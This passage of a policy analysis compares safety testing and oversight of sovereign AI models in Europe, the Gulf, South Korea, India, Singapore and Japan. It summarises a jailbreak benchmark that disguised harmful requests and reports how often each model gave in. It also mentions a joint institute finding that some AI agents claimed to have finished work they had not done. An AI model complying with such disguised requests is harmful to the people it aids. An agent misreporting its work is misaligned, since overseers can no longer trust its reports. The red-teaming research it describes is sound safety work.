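Many European sovereign models are currently too small for the Act's main safety duties to apply. Sweden's GPT-SW3 is an extreme case. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 320 billion tokens. That took about 7.7 × 10^22 operations, which is below even the rule-of-thumb threshold for a general-purpose model.

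There is a good argument for leaving such models alone. They are far less able than a frontier model to help with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack, and a 36-person unit has to prioritize. The argument is weaker for everyday harms. A less capable model can still misinform a benefits claimant or give a teenager dangerous advice, and the rules for high-risk systems, which would cover some of these cases, don't apply until December 2027.

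The law clearly strengthens testing, incident reporting and withdrawal for large models, including foreign ones. A French hospital gets the same protection under the Act's model rules whether it uses Mistral or GPT-6. European ownership mainly makes enforcement easier. For example, when a developer builds a product on its own model, the AI Office can usually inspect the developer's premises, but only those inside the EU. A company whose staff and assets are in Paris would also find it harder to resist an order to withdraw a model.

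Ownership can also make governments less willing to regulate. In late 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for foundation models with codes of conduct that companies would write themselves. France and Germany wanted to protect Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The Act kept binding rules, but the Commission now has to enforce them on companies that its industrial policy is meant to help. Its response when a European developer first breaks the rules for systemic risk will show whether it treats European companies as strictly as American ones.

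## What Gulf and Asian sovereign AI projects do about safety

Gulf states often run their countries' AI developers, whereas France and Germany wanted to protect theirs but didn't run them. In South Korea, private companies own the national models, but one ministry funds them, picks the winners and oversees the institute that tests them. Most Gulf and Asian projects train a model domestically or adapt an open-weight one, so the evidence mainly concerns testing and who can demand a correction.

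### One test across several countries

The most useful comparison is *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten leading global models and 27 local models from nine countries, each local model in its home country's main language. For each country, the researchers chose 50 kinds of harm, half of them specific to that country, such as fraud involving *jeonse*, the large deposit that many Korean tenants pay. They wrote three harmful requests for each kind and disguised each request in three ways, making 450 attempts per model.

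GPT-5.2 graded the answers, and its grades matched those of human annotators on 82.9 percent of a sample. It counted an attack as successful even if the tested model gave only partial help, and it separated proper refusals from irrelevant or incoherent replies. The table shows the four Gulf or Asian models for which Choi and colleagues give this full breakdown.

| Model | Country | Attack succeeded (%) | Irrelevant or incoherent reply (%) | Proper refusal (%) |
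|---|---|---|---|---|
| Param2 17B | India | 24.2 | 72.7 | 3.1 |
| Solar Open 100B | South Korea | 32.0 | 33.1 | 34.9 |
| Sarvam 105B | India | 34.7 | 1.6 | 63.7 |
| K-EXAONE 236B | South Korea | 45.6 | 3.6 | 50.8 |

Param2 almost never refused. It looks safest in the first column of results because, like the weak models in the Somali test, it mostly failed to give a relevant answer. Sarvam's larger model has the best record of the four because it usually understood the request and declined.

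Attacks succeeded at least 35 percent of the time against all three models from the United Arab Emirates (Falcon-H1, Jais 2 and K2 Think V2), all three from Japan, and SK Telecom's A.X K1. Some American models did no better. Attacks against GPT-5.4 succeeded 48.7 percent of the time on the Hindi prompts and 45.3 percent on the Korean prompts. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, they succeeded 36.7 percent of the time on the Hindi prompts and 61.8 percent on the Korean prompts.

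That comparison probably favors the national models, because Choi and colleagues kept only attacks that had already worked on an older or smaller model from OpenAI or Google, and those companies' newer models may share the same weaknesses. Only 2 percent of the Hindi attacks and 4.9 percent of the Korean ones worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which shows that much stronger resistance was possible.

The national models were also poor at detecting local taboos, so training a model at home evidently doesn't guarantee that it will catch local problems. In a second test, each model received everyday requests that contained a hidden cultural mistake, such as using red ink for name tags in South Korea. K-EXAONE detected 30 percent of the Korean mistakes, the best result of any local model, while Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 89 percent. Falcon-H1 detected 1 percent of the Emirati mistakes.

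### Eight projects compared

The next table compares the projects on the same five questions. A developer may test a model thoroughly and publish nothing, so the fact that it publishes little doesn't show that its practices are unsafe.

| Project | Form of control | Base model | Published safety tests or framework | Outside body with power to examine it | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon (UAE) | Trained at home, open weights | Its own | Tested by Choi and colleagues | State bodies, under the same rulers as the developer | Attacks succeeded at least 35% of the time |
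| K2 Think and G42 (UAE) | Open weights | Qwen 2.5 for the first version | G42 framework; developers' own tests; Choi and colleagues | State bodies, under the same rulers as the developer | G42 applies its own danger thresholds |
| ALLaM and HUMAIN (Saudi Arabia) | Adapted model, run by a state-backed company | Llama | Not among the models Choi and colleagues tested | The state data authority, which first developed ALLaM | No score comparable with the UAE's |
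| Fanar (Qatar) | Trained at home and adapted | Its own, and Google's Gemma | A published safety filter; not tested by Choi and colleagues | State bodies, under the government that funds it | No score comparable with the UAE's |
| National project (South Korea) | Trained at home, open weights | Its own | Choi and colleagues; some developers' own tests | Science ministry, but with no channel before release | No separate safety score in the competition results |
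| Sarvam (India) | Trained at home, open weights | Its own | Tested by Choi and colleagues | Safety institute, without legal power to demand a model | Weak oversight after release |
| SEA-LION (Singapore) | Mostly adapted, open weights | Llama, Gemma or Qwen, depending on version | Developer's warnings about missing safety training | Safety institute, by agreement | Users have to add safeguards |
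| LLM-jp and Rakuten AI (Japan) | Open weights | Its own for LLM-jp | LLM-jp's safety data; Choi and colleagues | Government can investigate and advise, but not fine | Attacks succeeded at least 35% of the time |

The European Commission may have stronger powers over some of these models than any other outside body. It can demand access to Falcon or K-EXAONE if the developer puts the model on the EU market, a right the developer's own government may not have.

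### When the state holds every role

Singh and Sengupta describe the UAE and Saudi Arabia as pursuing state-led AI sovereignty. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, develops Falcon. MBZUAI, a state-founded university, developed K2 Think with G42, which Computer Weekly describes as state-owned. G42 also sells AI services to the government, so the state is both an owner and a customer.

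The roles overlap even more in Saudi Arabia. The Saudi Data and AI Authority, which enforces the country's data protection law, developed ALLaM. The model has since moved to HUMAIN, a company owned by the sovereign wealth fund and chaired by the crown prince. An official who wanted to restrict ALLaM would be acting against a model that the authority built and the country's most powerful politician now oversees.

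Suppose a government tester finds that a national model explains how to commit benefit fraud when asked in the local dialect. The agency that funded the model would have to admit that it had bought a faulty product, the developer would lose sales, and the ministries using the model would have to suspend their chatbots. An independent regulator could order a correction without facing any of these consequences. But if the regulator answers to the same leaders as the agency, the developer and the ministries, its order would impose them all on its own superiors.

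The overlap also has an advantage. A state that owns and uses a model suffers from its faults, so its leaders have good reason to want honest internal tests for fraud or leaks. They can also order a correction without negotiating with a foreign company. But they have no such reason to look for harm that the state itself causes, such as surveillance of its critics. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether an internal test took place.

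An independent judiciary and media could check a regulator that failed to act, but the UAE has neither, according to Freedom House, an American organisation cited by Computer Weekly. The Gulf states also stayed out of the negotiations for the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, democracy and human rights, although they were welcome to join.

Singh and Sengupta's formal model gives another reason why such states may admit few outside inspectors. In the model, a government chooses a level of international openness, *O*, between 0 and 1. Openness brings benefits of g·ln(1 + kO), such as shared research and talent, and a cost of pO from greater dependence on foreigners. If the government puts a weight α on sovereignty and λ on risk, its best choice is

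O = (1 − α)·g/(λp) − 1/k.

With made-up values of g = 1, k = 10 and λp = 0.8, raising the weight on sovereignty from 0.3 to 0.7 lowers the best level of openness from about 0.78 to 0.28. The formula has no term for harm caused by the AI model itself. A foreign safety inspector would therefore increase the penalty for exposure, but the formula would not count the faults the inspector found. Singh and Sengupta still conclude that Saudi Arabia and the UAE do best with some openness and guardrails.

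### What Gulf developers publish

G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, as did Mistral. In February 2025, G42 published its safety framework, which sets thresholds for biological threats and hacking and links them to stronger safeguards. Like OpenAI, G42 decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold, but the framework is public, so critics can cite it when they challenge the company.

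The developers of the first K2 Think published safety tests, in which the model did worst on cybersecurity and data protection. Publishing a poor result is a good sign, though outsiders can't tell what else the developers tested. According to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, K2 Think was built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, so it may have inherited some of its strengths and weaknesses from a Chinese model.

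A computing institute at Hamad Bin Khalifa University developed Qatar's Fanar. Its researchers published FanarGuard, a filter that scores Arabic and English answers for harm and for how well they suit the local culture. This helps people who write in Arabic, but it combines two judgements, so an answer about religion could score badly because it is dangerous or because it offends official taste. A deployer should be able to see the two scores separately.

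Open weights partly make up for the lack of independence. Choi and colleagues could test the UAE's models on their own machines without Abu Dhabi's permission. They couldn't see the instructions and filters that Emirati ministries add, so their results apply to the published models, not the service officials use. Outsiders can't test the UAE government's version of ChatGPT this way because its weights aren't public.

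### South Korea's competition

South Korea's science ministry launched its national foundation model project in June 2025, aiming for at least 95 percent of the performance of leading global models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). In August it chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. The ministry planned to eliminate one team every six months, according to The Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies*. The government set aside about 200 billion won ($136 million) to support the teams (The Korea Times, 2025).

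The first elimination came in January 2026. Benchmarks counted for 40 points, an expert panel for 35 and users for 25. Auditors also examined the teams' technical reports and training logs. LG came first with 90.2 points, according to Particle.news' *South Korea Advances LG, SK Telecom and Upstage in Sovereign AI Race*. NC AI was eliminated because of its scores, and the ministry disqualified Naver Cloud over its foreign encoders. That left one team fewer than planned, so the ministry held an extra selection round, which the startup Motif Technologies won.

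The originality rule decided which models counted as domestic and had little to do with safety. Naver had signed the Seoul commitments and published a safety framework in 2024, but it still failed the rule. The audit did show that the ministry can obtain training logs when it wants them. Safety testers rarely get such records, which could help them learn what data a model was trained on and which faults its developer noticed.

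The second round kept the same split of 40, 35 and 25 points. 서 (2026) reports in *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두(종합)* that 25 of the benchmark points came from an index by the company Artificial Analysis and 15 from tests by the state-run National Information Society Agency. The index combines nine tests on subjects such as office work, coding, physics and handling long documents. One of the nine measures how often a model invents facts, but none measures whether it refuses harmful requests.

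Motif had the best score on the index, with 47 points to LG's 31, but was eliminated in August. In *독파모 2차전, 벤치마크 1위도 탈락…'사용성'이 승부 갈랐다*, 정 (2026) reports a vice minister's explanation that Motif's model did worse on usability. *모티프의 독파모 평가 이의 제기는 타당한가* (이, 2026) lists the total scores the ministry published after Motif objected: 70.6 for SK Telecom, 69.9 for Upstage, 69.0 for LG and 65.8 for Motif.

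Safety had no separate score in these results. The state agency's tests or the experts may have considered it, so we can't conclude that the ministry ignored it, but outsiders can't tell how much it counted. A separate safety score could have changed the outcome even with a small weight. If safety had been worth 10 points and the other scores had been scaled down to total 90, Motif would have trailed LG by about 2.9 points on those scores, and a 3-point lead on safety would have kept it in the competition.

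The state's control was also weakened because the teams released their models before the ministry announced its results on 18 August. All four teams had published the weights of their second-round models by 31 July, as 서 (2026) reports in *750B 초거대부터 최대 처리 토큰 수 100만개까지…'독파모 4강' 스펙 비교*. If the ministry's evaluators had found a dangerous fault, people who had already downloaded the model could have kept it. SK Telecom and LG also chose a licence that lets anyone alter and redistribute their models.

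### Who tests the Korean models

South Korea's AI Safety Institute tested 42 Korean and foreign models between January 2025 and April 2026. It published the models' names and the subjects of the tests, but hardly any results. People in the industry suspect it was reluctant to show how far the national models lag behind foreign ones, according to ZDNet Korea's *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* (2026). The institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, has promised to publish as much as possible from now on, unless the company behind a model refuses.

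The institute has reason to be cautious, because it belongs to ETRI, a research institute under the science ministry, which funds the national project and chooses the winners. ETRI was a member of NC AI's consortium until the ministry eliminated the team in January, so it was competing against companies whose models the safety institute might test. 윤 (2026) reports in *"전 국민 무료" 한국 정부가 내놓는 AI 서비스* that the ministry also plans to offer every citizen a free Korean chatbot. South Korea therefore has some of the same role conflicts as the Gulf, even though private companies own its models.

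The institute has published detailed results for only one model, Kanana Essence 1.5, from Kakao, which had applied unsuccessfully to join the national project. In December 2025 the ministry announced that the model had scored higher on safety than Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025). Both foreign models dated from 2024, so they were easy to beat. Kakao later reported that two of its newer models beat Gemma and Qwen on a Korean safety benchmark, but Edaily notes that Kakao helped develop the benchmark.

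*XL-SafetyBench*, co-written by two of the institute's researchers, names the national models and publishes their scores. It came out in May 2026, the same month as the institute's list, which gave no results. Researchers from KT, another unsuccessful applicant, also co-wrote the paper, which includes three of KT's rivals' models but none of its own. That is a reason for someone else to repeat the test, which anyone can do because the prompts are public.

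Developers' own tests can produce very different results from outside tests. LG reported that K-EXAONE scored above 90 percent on its own Korean safety benchmark, while attacks against it succeeded 45.6 percent of the time in the outside study. Both results may be right, because Choi and colleagues used disguised requests that had already worked against other models, and these are much harder to refuse than plain ones. A ministry that saw only LG's figure would still overestimate how well the model resists a determined attacker.

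None of the 42 tests took place before a model's release. South Korea has no legal or institutional channel for receiving an unreleased model and inspecting it, according to Money Today's *[Exclusive] Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026). The ministry replied that other governments publish even less, and that Japan, Singapore and several others had published no evaluations of commercial models. The ministry was defending its own record, but South Korea's institute is indeed under scrutiny partly because it published a list.

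Safety test results also go out of date quickly. In November, LG released K-EXAONE 2.5 after eight weeks of further training that reportedly raised its performance by 70 percent (전 (2026), *LG AI연구원, 'K-엑사원 2.5' 무료로 푼다*). A safety test of the version in the August competition would be weak evidence about K-EXAONE 2.5.

### What the AI Basic Act adds

South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect in January 2026. The act supports the AI industry, gives the safety institute a legal basis and sets rules for generative and "high-impact" AI, according to the Ministry of Science and ICT (2024). Developers of the largest models must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life and report the results to the ministry.

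Those duties begin at 10^26 training operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. K-EXAONE 2.0 has 750 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them to process each token, so training takes about 6 × 37 billion operations per token. To reach the Korean threshold, LG would have had to train it on

10^26 / (6 × 37 × 10^9) ≈ 4.5 × 10^14 tokens,

or 450 trillion, which is 30 times as many as Switzerland's Apertus used. The other second-round models use even fewer parameters per token. The Act's strictest safety duties therefore almost certainly don't apply to any of the national models.

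Other duties depend on how someone uses a model, for example in healthcare or hiring. The ministry can investigate violations and order corrections, but the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. It promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. It would also be investigating companies it had selected and funded.

### A larger programme without a safety test

The competition continues, with two finalists due in February 2027. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that the government also plans a separate frontier AI programme, which will start in March with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion). That is almost nine times the 530 billion won that 윤 gives for the whole original project. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said the programme was needed partly to respond to cybersecurity threats.

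A model that is good at defending networks will probably also be good at attacking them, so the new programme makes the lack of testing before release much more serious. The government could fix this without a new law by making funding conditional on a test by the safety institute and requiring developers to wait for the result before they publish any weights. An institute outside the science ministry could more easily give an unwelcome verdict.

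### India, Singapore and Japan

Sarvam is a private company, though India's IT ministry chose it to build a national model. India announced a safety institute in January 2025 and organised it as a network of research bodies. The institute advises and develops tests, but it cannot legally make Sarvam hand over a model. Sarvam's good result in the outside study therefore seems due more to the company than to any official examination. Param2, from the publicly funded BharatGen project, did far worse with the same government and institute in place.

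Singapore's SEA-LION comes from AI Singapore, a government-funded programme. The documentation for several versions warns that the developers haven't trained the model for safety and that users should do this themselves. The warning is unusually frank, and the approach is reasonable for research, but a small company that builds a chatbot on SEA-LION may lack the staff to do its own safety training.

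AI Singapore also helped create Indonesia's Sahabat-AI, so the same approach is used in more than one country. Choi and colleagues tested two versions of Sahabat-AI, and attacks succeeded at least 35 percent of the time against each. They ran the models in compressed form on ordinary processors, which may have affected the results.

Singapore relies more on tests of finished services. The head of AIDX, a private testing company there, said in *AI도 출시 전 '안전검사'…AIDX가 키우는 싱가포르 제3자 검증 생태계* (정, 2026) that a safe model doesn't guarantee a safe service. AIDX has about 10,000 test cases. Its approach suits a country that mostly adapts other people's models, because the tests check the prompts, filters and data that the deployer added. But the company launching the service normally chooses and pays the tester, which creates another conflict of interest.

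Singapore's safety institute also worked with South Korea's to test whether AI agents leak sensitive data. Their report, published in June 2026, found that some agents completed their tasks well but handled private information badly, and that some claimed to have finished work they hadn't done. The institutes called the models A, B and C, so buyers can learn which problems to look for but can't tell which models had them.

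Japan's national work is spread across several developers. LLM-jp, a consortium led by the National Institute of Informatics, trains open models and has published Japanese examples of how to answer dangerous questions carefully. Its LLM-jp-4 model still gave irrelevant or incoherent replies to 39.6 percent of the attacks. Rakuten built its AI 3.0 model under a government support programme. The model has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion at a time, the same as China's DeepSeek-V3, which suggests that Rakuten adapted that model. Adapting it would probably have disqualified Rakuten's model from South Korea's competition.

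Japan has had a safety institute since February 2024, but the country's 2025 AI law relies on cooperation and carries no fines. The institute has contributed to the international network's joint tests, so its main influence is on testing methods, and it can't compel Rakuten to fix or withdraw a model.

### What safety practice seems to follow

The differences between these models have little to do with region. Sarvam properly refused 63.7 percent of the attacks and Param2 only 3.1 percent, although both come from India and faced the same Hindi prompts. The two South Korean models with full results were 16 points apart.

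The type of government doesn't clearly predict how a model behaves. Attacks succeeded at least 35 percent of the time against every model tested from the UAE and Japan. Without comparable results for ALLaM and Fanar, one can't say whether the Gulf's state-led projects are more or less safe than Asia's.

A country's form of government affects what outsiders can find out. In South Korea, a losing team challenged the ministry and got the scores published, journalists exposed the untested releases, and legislators questioned the minister. None of this made K-EXAONE harder to attack, but it created pressure to improve. A Saudi engineer who raised the same concerns about ALLaM would take a much greater personal risk.

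Safety institutes improve testing methods more than they improve models. South Korea, Japan and India all have one, and their models range from fairly resistant to barely coherent. No published evidence shows that the models would be worse without the institutes, though they might be. An institute that can't test a model before release or publish an unwelcome score has little influence over the developer.

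Resources matter less than one might expect, if model size is a fair measure of them. Among the 27 local models, attacks succeeded 63.5 percent of the time against those with more than 50 billion parameters and 60.5 percent against those with fewer than 10 billion. The large models gave fewer incoherent replies, so they had a somewhat higher rate of proper refusals, about 24 percent compared with 18 percent for the small ones. Among global models from well-funded companies, attacks succeeded 98.8 percent of the time against Mistral Large 3 and 2.8 percent against Claude Sonnet 4.5.

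The developer's own priorities therefore seem to explain the most, though this conclusion is tentative because there are only a few models per country. A government that funds a model can influence those priorities through its grant terms. South Korea has enforced such terms, disqualifying even Naver for using someone else's weights.
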